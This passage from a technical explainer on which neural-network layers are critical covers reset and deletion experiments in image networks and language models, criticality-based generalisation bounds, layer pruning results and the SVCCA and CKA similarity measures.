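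For a layer with k weights, write s for the ratio α²‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖²/σ². The layer contributes k log(1 + s/k) to the penalty. Because log(1 + x) is never greater than x, this contribution is at most s, so the number of weights drops out. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, the bound takes roughly this form:

error on new data ≤ ε + √[(μ/4 + log(n/δ) + smaller terms) / (n − 1)]

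Here μ is the sum of the ratios over all layers.

The theorem applies only to the perturbed network, whose layers have been moved back towards their starting values and had noise added. Chatterji and colleagues extend it to the original network by assuming that these changes never reduce the error on new data, which they conjecture is true for almost any realistic data and the usual training methods. In their ResNet-18, test error rose steadily along the path back, which supports the assumption. A badly overfitted network could violate it, though, because moving the layers back might undo some of the overfitting.

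The theorem also involves perturbing all the layers at once, while the score comes from testing each layer with the others intact. Since joint resets can do far more damage than single ones, adding up separate scores could make a network look more tolerant than it is.

The bound also gives no useful guarantee here. The lowest criticality among the nine CIFAR-10 networks in the main comparison is 170,000. With 50,000 training images, the square-root term is at least √(170,000 / 4 / 49,999), or about 0.92. Adding the 10% threshold gives a bound of 102%, even without the smaller terms. The score could still help identify which of several networks will generalise best.

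### Ranking nine architectures

Chatterji and colleagues tested this with four ResNets, two VGGs, a DenseNet and two fully connected networks. A DenseNet passes each layer's output directly to many later layers. The fully connected networks each had two layers below the classifier, with 5,000 and 1,000 units in the smaller network and 10,000 and 2,000 in the larger. They trained every network until its training loss fell below 0.19 on CIFAR-10 or 0.25 on CIFAR-100.

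The "gap" below is test error minus training error, in percentage points. The scores are in units of 100,000, and a lower score should mean a smaller gap.

| Network | CIFAR-10 gap | CIFAR-10 score | CIFAR-100 gap | CIFAR-100 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.61 | 2.2 | 30.6 | 16 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 29.3 | 14 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 31.1 | 19 |
| ResNet-101 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 25.5 | 13 |
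| DenseNet-121 | 7.8 | 4.1 | 35.3 | 26 |
| VGG-11 | 8.51 | 2.8 | 43.5 | 2.4 |
| VGG-16 | 7.47 | 2.7 | 32.69 | 46 |
| Fully connected, smaller | 29.83 | 57 | 57.59 | 120 |
| Fully connected, larger | 26.45 | 62 | 53.17 | 230 |

The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of networks that a measure orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a completely reversed one gives −1. Network criticality scored 0.55 on both datasets, so it ordered 28 of the 36 pairs correctly. A plain PAC-Bayes measure, which allows noise but doesn't move the layers back, scored 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on CIFAR-100. Total squared distance from the starting weights scored 0.38 and 0.33. Measures that multiply the sizes of the layers' weights had negative scores.

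On CIFAR-10, four of the eight mistakes involve ResNet-101. It had the third-smallest gap but the seventh-lowest score, although Chatterji and colleagues list it among the networks ranked correctly. On CIFAR-100, six of the eight mistakes involve VGG-11, which had the lowest score but the third-largest gap. It is the only network whose score was lower on the harder CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the score put the two fully connected networks in the wrong order.

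Those two networks make the overall result look stronger than it is. Both generalised much worse than the other seven and had much higher scores, so 14 of the pairs were easy to rank. Without them, τ falls to 0.33 on both datasets. Criticality still does better than the plain PAC-Bayes measure, whose τ falls to about 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and −0.24 on CIFAR-100. But the gaps for ResNet-34, ResNet-101 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 are 6.3, 6.4 and 6.6, which are so close that we can't tell whether their order is stable without repeated training runs.

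In another test, criticality correctly ranked a ResNet-18 trained on true CIFAR-10 labels (4.62% error) above one trained with 20% of the labels randomly changed (35% error). The second network also trained without the flipped and cropped copies of images that usually help a network to generalise, which weakens the test.

The measure failed when only the width changed. Chatterji and colleagues trained four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each with twice as many channels as the one before. As width increased, the gap shrank from 6.27 to 2.88 points, but criticality rose from 100,000 to 670,000. Criticality and every other measure they tried ranked the four networks in reverse order, with a τ of −1. On CIFAR-100, criticality had a τ of −0.66.

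This is awkward because wider networks tend to have more robust upper layers in the reset test. Part of the explanation may be that the score sums squared changes over all the weights, and wider networks have many more weights. Total squared distance rose almost fourfold from the narrowest network to the widest. The noise may also contribute, because the same σ creates a larger total disturbance when applied to more weights.

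### What very wide networks explain

The weights of a very wide network barely move during training because small changes to many weights add up. Consider a unit with 100 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and random weights of about 0.1 in size. Its score, the weighted sum of its inputs, is typically about 1 in size. Raising the score by 1 takes a change of 0.01 in each weight, or about 10%. With 10,000 inputs and weights of about 0.01, the typical score is still about 1, but the same increase takes a change of only 0.0001 in each weight, or about 1%.

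When the weights stay very close to their starting values, the network's output is approximately its starting output plus a separate contribution from each layer's changes. Resetting one layer removes only that layer's contribution, so the network still works if that contribution is small. Resetting many layers removes many contributions at once, which would help to explain why the network often fails when robust layers are reset together.

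The explanation is partial because it doesn't determine which layers make large contributions. Small movements can also have causes other than width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) uses "lazy training" to mean training in which a model behaves like a linear approximation around its starting weights. Almost any model can train this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant, because tiny weight changes then produce large changes in the output. *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (2024) likewise identifies the scale of the starting output as the main influence on whether training is lazy. In the 2018 paper, experiments on two-layer networks and deep convolutional networks suggested that lazy training is undesirable in practice.

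The results for the four ResNet-18s partly match the theory's prediction. The widest had about 64 times as many weights as the narrowest, but its total squared distance was less than four times as large, so the typical weight moved only about a quarter as far. This is partly because wider networks start with smaller weights. But the total distance still grew with width, and so did the criticality score.

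### Starting from pre-trained weights

Many networks are trained by transfer learning, where they start a new task with weights learned on another one. Resetting a layer to its starting values then returns it to weights that are already useful. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took networks trained on ImageNet and continued training them on other images, including chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. They compared these networks with ones that started from random weights.

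On the X-rays, the pattern of critical layers was similar for both kinds of start, except that the final layer became critical in the pre-trained network. This makes sense because the final layer has to produce medical diagnoses, and its pre-trained weights were not trained for that task.

Neyshabur and colleagues also changed the criticality measure. They scaled the noise to the size of each layer's weights, since noise that barely disturbs large weights can overwhelm small ones. They followed both the straight line back to the initial weights and the path training had taken, which they traced through saved checkpoints. They started from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which they found more informative than the final weights.

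With this version, the valleys became narrower towards the output, so the upper layers were more critical. Plain networks trained from random weights show the opposite pattern, but the two tests remove different things. A lower layer reset to its ImageNet weights can still detect edges and textures, which are useful for many kinds of images. The upper layers have to adapt more to the new task. However, the first convolution remained critical in the reset test, so even the lowest layer's additional training could matter.

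Comparisons of activations support this account. On the X-rays, the CKA similarity between the network before and after further training was 0.62 at the first convolution but only 0.05 in the last stage. Two networks that started from the same pre-trained weights and trained on clip art ended 178 units apart in total weight distance, compared with 822 for two that started from random weights. Accuracy did not drop sharply along a straight line between the weights of the two networks that started pre-trained, but it did between those of the two that started from random weights.

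### Later tests of related measures

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures of generalisation change too much in response to small changes in training. One example is the path norm, which combines the weights along every route through a network. They trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. For small training sets, the path norm was about 100,000 with ordinary gradient descent and momentum. Switching to the Adam optimiser reduced it to about 0.1, and cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it to 100,000 or more, although the test error barely changed.

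A PAC-Bayes measure was much less sensitive to these choices. But with the architecture and training settings fixed, it gave nearly identical values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the network's test errors on them differed clearly. Module criticality distinguished between datasets better in Chatterji and colleagues' experiments, where eight of the nine networks had higher criticality scores on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

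The main experiments of Zhang and Louis don't include module criticality, so they neither confirm nor refute it. The score is exposed to some of the same problems because it depends on the size of weight changes and, in its original form, on a fixed amount of noise. Zhang and Louis describe a way of training that makes the weights much larger without changing any of the network's predictions, which can enormously inflate a measure that depends on the raw size of the weights. The 2020 version of criticality scales the noise to the weights, so it should be less vulnerable, but nobody has shown that it avoids this inflation.

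Mason-Williams and colleagues found evidence against measures that ignore the data. They found that measures based on data had some ability to predict which layers were critical, and they recommend developing those instead. Module criticality is based on data, since it uses training images at every step.

Zhang and Louis obtained better results from a bound based on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training examples. The bound tracked the difficulty of the dataset and the improvement from more training data. To calculate it, they approximated the network by an extremely wide one, so the bound cannot reflect the choice of optimiser or the features that a real network learns. It also gives a single value for a whole architecture on a given dataset, so it is unsuitable for grading individual layers.

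## Which layers language models need

In plain image networks, resetting a lower layer usually ruins the output, but resetting an upper one usually doesn't. It is hard to say whether language models follow the same pattern, because most researchers who study them instead delete one layer, or several neighbouring layers, and run what is left.

### Why researchers delete layers instead of resetting them

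A modern language model is a stack of transformer layers that predicts the next token of a text. Each layer adds its output to a list of numbers that runs up through the whole stack, known as the residual stream. Write xₖ for the stream as it enters layer k, and f for what the layer computes from it:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + f(xₖ, θₖ)

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that the residual stream at the top of the model is the sum of the original input and one term from every layer. Deleting a layer removes its term. The layers above still receive a usable input, though not quite the one they trained with. The change passes through every layer above the deleted one, so deleting a lower layer should do more harm than deleting an upper one.

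Deleting a layer from a network without shortcuts (residual connections) cuts the only path through it. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, cite earlier work in which ResNets, which have shortcuts, still worked after losing a layer, while convolutional networks without shortcuts did not. When they repeated the experiment on transformers, only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised the perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (a perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens). Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, suspect that training with residual connections produces many fairly shallow sub-networks working in parallel, so the model doesn't depend heavily on any one path.

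A deleted layer adds nothing to the stream, whereas a reset layer adds f(xₖ, θₖ(0)), a vector computed from random weights. That vector may do more damage than adding nothing, or less if the layers above have adjusted to something in the random starting weights that survived training. Deletion is more practical than resetting because it doesn't require checkpoint 0, which developers of language models rarely release, and it leaves a smaller model that costs less to run. Much of the evidence therefore comes from people who want to compress models.

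### Reset tests on transformers

Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, ran a close equivalent of the image experiments. They trained translation models with six encoder layers, which process the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which produce the translation. They tested each of the 30 attention and feed-forward parts separately, measuring how far its weights could move back along the straight line to their starting values before translation quality fell by 0.5 BLEU. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and their English–German model scored 27.56. They also deleted each part by replacing its output with zeros.

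The two tests mostly agreed. Unlike plain image networks, these transformers depended most on layers near both the input and the output, in the lower encoder and the upper decoder. In the decoder, the feed-forward parts mattered more than self-attention. The pattern held for other random initializations and for deeper and wider models.

The deletion and reset tests gave different results for the feed-forward parts at the bottom of the decoder. Deleting them did a lot of harm, but moving their weights a long way back towards their initial values did little. So a deletion result can't simply replace a reset result, even in a model where the two usually match.

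Other findings resemble those from image networks. Models trained on more sentences had more essential parts. Removing three or four unimportant parts together did no harm, but removing more badly damaged the translations. Wang and Tu also trained a new model without the seven least important parts. It scored 27.60 on English–German, as good as the full model, but 40.40 on English–French, against the full model's 40.75. As in the image networks, removing several parts before training does much less harm than removing them afterwards.

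*Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes a less strict test on BERT, a 12-layer language model used mainly for classifying text. The researchers reset one layer at a time to random weights, then trained the whole model on a new task. This made little difference, except when they reset the first layer before training the model to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Because they trained the model after each reset, the result shows that it can recover from losing a layer's weights, but not that it could work without retraining.

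### How many layers a model can lose

The experiment that drew wide attention to the question was on models that generate text. Gromov and colleagues took seven of them, with 2.7 to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers, and deleted blocks of adjacent layers. To choose a block of n layers, they compared the direction of the stream before and after every possible block:

d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine similarity of the two vectors)

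This angular distance is 0 if the block leaves the direction unchanged and 0.5 if the new direction is at right angles to the old. They deleted the block with the smallest distance and joined the layers on either side of it. They then repaired the model with a little further training, on at most 328 million tokens of ordinary web text. They used QLoRA, a memory-efficient method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

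The main test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Scores stayed nearly flat as layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. Most of the deleted layers were in the upper half. A cruder method, which removes layers from the second-to-last downwards without measuring anything, worked badly before the repair but almost as well as the main method after it.

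The upper half of Llama-2 does contribute to its performance. The loss on next-token prediction rose steadily with the share of layers removed, even after repair and even where the MMLU score was flat. Removing any layers also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations. The upper layers might be needed for reasoning, or whenever a model has to write many tokens before answering. They had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and its score again stayed fairly flat as they removed layers. They took this as initial evidence for the reasoning explanation. The evidence is weak, because writing out the reasoning had already lowered the intact model's score from about 69% to 43%, so it had less room to fall. A simple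 division by test format doesn't explain the HellaSwag result, since HellaSwag is also multiple-choice.

### The explanation from normalisation

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, deleted single layers from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models without any repair, and again found that many upper layers hardly affected MMLU. They blame the position of layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard spread. The original transformer normalised after adding a layer's output to the stream (Post-LN). Most current language models normalise only the copy of the stream that the layer receives (Pre-LN):

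Post-LN: xₖ₊₁ = LN(xₖ + f(xₖ))

Pre-LN: xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + f(LN(xₖ))

With Pre-LN, nothing shrinks the stream itself, so it keeps growing. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the stream's length after L layers is about √L. This is because the cross terms average out to zero, which makes the expected squared length L. The second layer's vector is then as long as the stream it joins and turns the stream by about 45 degrees. The sixty-fifth layer's vector joins a stream of length 8 and turns it by only 7 degrees. To have the same influence, that layer's output would have to be eight times as long. Training could increase the upper layers' weights to compensate, but weight decay works against that.

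The growth also affects learning. The derivative of a Pre-LN layer's output with respect to its input is the identity matrix plus a term that shrinks as the stream's spread increases, because normalisation divides by that spread. If that term is close to zero, the layer passes its input on almost unchanged.

How strong this effect should be depends on how fast the variance of the residual stream grows with depth. Sun and colleagues state in their abstract that it grows exponentially, but their lemma proves only that the growth is between linear and exponential. The conclusion that very high layers become near-identity maps relies on the exponential case. The lemma also assumes that inputs and weights are independent and normally distributed, which probably stops being true during training.

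The experimental evidence is stronger. *Mix-LN* (2024) compares two Llama-style models of 130 million weights that differ only in where they normalise. In the Pre-LN model, most layers after the first could be removed with negligible loss of performance. In the Post-LN model, the lower layers could be removed, but the top three or so were critical. Sun and colleagues also trained such a pair and saw the same reversal. So the location of the dispensable layers depends on where the model normalises, not on depth alone.

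Nobody can easily repeat that comparison in larger models, because Post-LN fails to train. Sun and colleagues report these perplexities, where lower is better:

| Weights | Post-LN | Pre-LN | Pre-LN with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 26.95 | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 1,409.79 | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 1,368.33 | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 1,390.75 | 17.02 | 15.71 |

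The last column shows their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer k by 1/√k. This makes the upper layers' outputs smaller and slows the growth of the stream. In the 130-million-weight model, the variance at the top layer reached about 175 without scaling and 25 with it. Deleting upper layers also reduced accuracy more in the scaled model, which suggests that those layers had learned something useful.

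An independent test found less benefit from the scaling. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights with and without it. Scaling lowered the smaller model's loss slightly, from 2.18 to 2.16, but raised the larger one's from 1.96 to 1.97. With scaling, the larger model did better on a set of artificial reasoning tasks (44.4% against 34.8%) and worse on mathematical word problems (11.0% against 13.8%). By Kapl and colleagues' measures, it also relied on its upper layers even less than the unscaled model did. The length of training might explain the conflict with Sun and colleagues' results. Kapl and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-weight model on 400 billion tokens, while Sun and colleagues trained their 1-billion-weight model on 8.9 billion, so the scaling may mainly speed up early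 progress.

Kapl and colleagues had more success with growing a model during training. They started with a few layers and repeatedly inserted copies of the middle ones, which then trained along with the rest. Their version of the method, LIDAS, matched the loss of an ordinary 1.7-billion-weight model, raised the score on word problems from 13.8% to 18.6%, and made training about 29% faster. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. Since the grown models had the same architecture as the ordinary one, Pre-LN doesn't force upper layers to contribute little, though it may make it easy for them to end up that way.

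### What the upper half contributes

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics problems with one layer skipped and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the lower half changed the contributions of many later layers. Skipping one in the upper half had little effect on later layers, but it harmed the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping a lower layer did.

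They then skipped a layer only while the model processed the earlier part of a text, and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. For most layers in the upper half, there was almost no effect. These layers seem to adjust the probabilities of the next token without computing anything the model uses for later tokens. Consistent with this, when the model's output classifier is applied directly to the residual stream at intermediate layers, its top five predictions start to agree with the final ones from around the middle of the stack.

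This account helps reconcile the earlier results. A multiple-choice score depends only on which of four options has the highest probability. Small adjustments to the probabilities of thousands of other tokens don't affect the score, but they do affect the loss, which rose with every layer that Gromov and colleagues removed.

Csordás and colleagues also expected models to use more layers on harder problems, since a layer can only build on results from the layers below. They calculated a depth score, an average of the layer numbers weighted by each layer's influence on later layers and later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps needed to answer a question. However, they used only 20 examples at each level, and the score excludes work that affects only the current token. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*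 (2025) likewise finds that Qwen2.5 models underuse their depth across different sizes, training methods and tasks, but describes some of its own measures as unstable.

### Tests that a thinned model fails

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, separated the format of a test from its content by scoring the same MMLU questions in two ways. They deleted one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When they compared the probabilities of the given options, only the lowest layers appeared to matter. When the model had to generate its answer, deleting middle and upper layers also lowered scores substantially. This seems to conflict with the flat curve that Gromov and colleagues found for written-out MMLU answers, though their model was almost nine times as large, and in their experiments larger models generally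 tolerated more deletion.

Which layers matter also depends on the task. When LLaMA-3.1-8B had to look up the value for a given key, deleting one of its first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while deleting higher layers did almost nothing. On GSM8K, deleting any one of certain layers, including 6, 23 and 35, lowered Qwen3-8B's score by more than 50 points. Song and colleagues summarise this as knowledge and retrieval depending on the lower layers and reasoning on the upper ones. Their LLaMA results don't fully fit that summary, since the model's GSM8K score depended most on lower and middle layers.

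Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, asked whether repair can close the gap. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models and trained what was left on answers written by the intact model. The Llama model recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests that require generated answers, such as mathematics and programming. They then made the repair as favourable as they could, updating all the weights and training on answers to GSM8K's own practice problems. These are the GSM8K scores, in per cent:

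| Model | Intact | Pruned | Best after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | not given | 11.3 |

More training doesn't obviously solve the problem. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a published model whose developers removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and then trained the remainder on about 94 billion tokens. After some further training, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the comparison model's score. This result is only suggestive, because Minitron's training data was different and more of its layers were removed. None of these experiments rules out recovery with an amount of training closer to the original.

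Deleting layers can damage a language model's answers even when small errors have no chance to accumulate. Shrestha and colleagues gave models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both the probability of the correct token and the share of sums for which it ranked first. Accumulated errors could still explain some of the damage in longer answers, since a model that picked an acceptable token 99% of the time would get through a 100-token solution without an error only 37% of the time. In Qwen, deleting layer 23 sharply increased unbalanced parentheses in the code it wrote, but summaries of news articles mostly stayed stable, although they also have to be generated.

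So only some generated text gets worse. The damage is greatest where one wrong token makes the answer wrong, and the layers that cause it differ from model to model.

It is less clear how well factual recall survives the removal of layers. The multiple-choice results show that a thinned model can still recognise many facts, but recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, measured this gap after removing half of a model's individual weights rather than whole layers. They selected questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly both with and without a list of options. After pruning, the model could still pick the right answer but no longer produce it for 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English.

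When pruning made the model miss an answer, the correct first token often still ranked third or fourth among its candidates. Across all the questions in one subset, pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's first choice from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share with a correct answer somewhere in ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Some answers counted as failures were also vaguer rather than false. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century".

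If deleting layers has a similar effect, a model could score well on multiple-choice questions even though it had lost many answers that a little further training would bring back. The arithmetic test of Shrestha and colleagues doesn't show whether this happens. The correct token became much less probable and ranked first less often, but neither measure shows whether it stayed among the top few candidates.

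### The two ends of the stack

Most of these studies agree with the image results about the lowest layers. Deleting them usually does severe damage, and Shrestha and colleagues generally left the first layer out of their single-layer tests because deleting it gave such poor results. But deleting some of the other low layers in their Qwen model had minimal effect.

*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a stranger pattern for SmolLM2-135M, a model with 30 layers numbered from 0. Deleting layer 11 multiplied the perplexity by more than 600, and deleting layer 1 multiplied it by 28. Deleting layer 0 left the perplexity unchanged, and deleting layer 17 improved it very slightly. The result for layer 0 conflicts with nearly all the other evidence, and it comes from one small model. The result for layer 11 is easier to believe, because deleting middle layers also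 damages larger models.

The last layer often behaves differently from the ones just below it. In most of the models that Gromov and colleagues examined, blocks of neighbouring upper layers changed the residual stream very little, but blocks that included the last layer changed it about as much as any in the model. Csordás and colleagues found that layers' contributions fall around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B and grow again in the last few layers. A few layers at the top also affected later tokens, unlike the rest of the upper half.

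Layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, is one of the three whose deletion ruined the model's GSM8K score. Song and colleagues then removed the layer's 32 attention heads one at a time (a head is one of several attention operations that run side by side within a layer). Most removals made little or no difference, but removing certain single heads lowered the score by around 60 percentage points.

The last layer's position may be part of the reason. The output classifier works directly on the residual stream as the last layer leaves it, so no later trained layer can compensate for a disturbance. Whatever the cause, Gromov and colleagues advise against ever deleting the last layer, and even their crude method of pruning from the top keeps it.

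## Measuring when each layer settles

To find when each layer settles, researchers use checkpoints saved during training. They run the same inputs, say 1,000 test images, through the network at each checkpoint and record every layer's activations. They then score how similar each layer's activations are to its activations at the final checkpoint, and plot each layer's score against training time. A layer has settled once its curve comes close to 1 and stays there. Resetting or deleting a layer shows whether the finished network needs it, but not when it settled.

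Every curve ends at 1 because the last point compares the final checkpoint with itself. The useful information is therefore how early the curve rises, but researchers have no agreed threshold above which a layer counts as settled. The result also depends on when training stopped, because a layer that drifts at a steady pace looks unsettled until shortly before the end, whenever that is.

### The trouble with matching neurons

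Raghu and colleagues treat a neuron as a list of numbers, its output on each of the chosen inputs. This makes it easy to correlate each neuron's outputs during training with the same neuron's outputs at the end. But these correlations can be misleading as a score for the whole layer, because a layer can rearrange information among its neurons without gaining or losing any.

Suppose two neurons output a and b at an early checkpoint, where a and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance. By the end of training, the same neurons output a + b and a − b. Each neuron's correlation with its final version is only about 0.71 in magnitude, which makes the layer look unsettled at the early checkpoint. But the layer above takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can still recover a by adding the two new outputs and halving the result.

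Separately trained networks are even harder to compare. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) points out that corresponding neurons in two copies of a model may have entirely different roles.

Single neurons are also a poor unit of comparison because useful information is spread over many of them. In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, Raghu and colleagues found that 25 well-chosen weighted sums of neurons preserved nearly all of the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a related test, 20 such sums did better than 100 individual neurons. They therefore compare whole layers. They treat a layer as the set of all patterns that weighted sums of its neurons can produce over the chosen inputs, and measure how well two such sets align.

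### SVCCA

Their score comes from singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which first finds the directions in which a layer's outputs vary most. Each direction is a weighted sum of neurons. SVCCA keeps just enough directions to account for 99% of the variance and discards the rest, which are mostly noise.

The next step, canonical correlation analysis or CCA, takes the directions kept from the early checkpoint and those kept from the final one. It looks for one weighted sum from each set such that the two correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs, and records that correlation as ρ₁. Then it finds the best-correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, records ρ₂, and continues until the smaller set runs out. The SVCCA score is the average:

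ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k

where k is the number of directions in the smaller set. In the example with a and b, both correlations are 1, so the layer counts as fully settled.

Raghu and colleagues use an example to show why the first step, discarding low-variance directions, is needed. They compare a layer of 50 directions with two layers of 200. Both larger layers contain those 50 directions, but the remaining 150 are noise in one layer and useful in the other. CCA alone gives identical results for the two comparisons. Discarding low-variance directions first separates them, as long as the noise is small.

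For a convolutional layer, they treat each channel as one neuron and join its outputs at every position in every image into one list. With 64 channels, 1,000 images and outputs of 32 by 32, this gives 64 lists of about a million numbers each. This works when both sets of activations come from the same layer, because matching entries in the lists then refer to the same patch of the same image.

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) found that many individual correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. To see whether those directions mattered, they compared a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, and picked out the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched directions. The best-matched directions stayed stable for the rest of training, while the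 worst-matched soon lost their correlation with the layer's later states. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise the network did not need, and that averaging them equally with the rest makes a layer look less settled than it is.

Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA, weights each correlation by how much of the layer's original output its direction accounts for. If one direction has 90% of the weight and a correlation of 0.95, and the other has 10% of the weight and a correlation of 0.35, the plain average is 0.65 and the weighted average is 0.89.

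### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, found a more basic problem with CCA. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, weighted sums of its neurons can generally produce any pattern over those inputs. CCA then finds a perfect match between any two such layers, whatever they have learned. This can easily happen with convolutional layers, which often have more neurons than a dataset has images.

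Their alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how a layer treats pairs of inputs. If an early checkpoint gives similar activations to the same pairs of images as the final one does, the score is high. Write X for a table of the layer's activations at the early checkpoint, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and Y for the same table at the end of training. Subtract from each column its own average. Then:

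CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is the sum, over all inputs, of a final neuron's output times an early neuron's output. The bars ‖·‖ denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator therefore measures the total match between early and final neurons, and the denominator rescales it so that identical tables score 1.

For example, suppose one neuron has activations (−1, 1, 0) on three inputs at the end of training and (−1, 0, 1) at an early checkpoint. Both sets already average zero. Their products are 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1, so the numerator is 1² = 1. The squared activations add up to 2 at each checkpoint, so the denominator is 2 × 2 = 4 and the score is 0.25. At a later checkpoint, the activations are (−2, 1, 1). The products with the final activations add up to 3 and the later checkpoint's squared activations add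 up to 6, so the score is 3² / (6 × 2) = 0.75, which means the neuron has moved most of the way to its final behaviour.

For a single neuron, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. SVCCA averages correlations without squaring them, so it would give 0.5 and 0.87 for the same two checkpoints, and a score of 0.8 on one measure is not equivalent to 0.8 on the other. Neither score changes if all of a layer's activations double or switch sign.

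SVCCA and CKA can also disagree about whether a layer has settled, because CKA gives much more weight to directions with high variance. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons, one with a variance of 9 that already gives its final outputs, and one with a variance of 1 whose outputs are still unrelated to its final ones. SVCCA keeps both directions and averages their correlations of 1 and 0, which gives 0.5. CKA gives 81/82, or about 0.99. CKA's score is far too high if the layers above rely on the low-variance neuron, while SVCCA's is far too low if they ignore it.

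Kornblith and colleagues compared the scores by training ten convolutional networks of ten layers on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start. For every layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one in the same position. This was true 99.3% of the time with CKA, but only 9.9% or 15.1% of the time with SVCCA, depending on how they combined the correlations. The SVCCA results are close to chance. On transformers, all the scores they tried did clearly better than chance.

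Matching layers across separately trained networks is harder than following one network through training, where all checkpoints share a starting point. SVCCA's failure at the harder task therefore does not invalidate the curves Raghu and colleagues drew with it, but it is a reason to value agreement between different scores over a result from SVCCA alone.

### Relative weight change

Recording activations at every checkpoint takes time and storage. Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, track the weights instead. After each epoch they calculate, for each layer:

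relative weight change = ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖₁ / ‖wₜ₋₁‖₁

Here w is the list of the layer's weights and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If a layer's two weights go from (0.50, −0.50) to (0.52, −0.49), the change is 0.03 / 1.00, or 3%. The calculation needs no input data or final checkpoint, so it can run during training.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that a layer whose weights change very little over a long period is close to its best values. But their measure tracks how fast the weights change, not how close they are to a final state. A layer that changes by 1% in every epoch has a lower score throughout than one that starts at 20% and slows to 2%, although only the second layer shows any sign of settling. The learning rate also affects the measure, because it scales every step.

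Batch normalisation adds another complication because it rescales a layer's outputs. Multiplying the layer's weights by ten therefore leaves the network's predictions essentially unchanged, but a step of the same size then changes the weights by a tenth as much, relative to their size.

### Image networks

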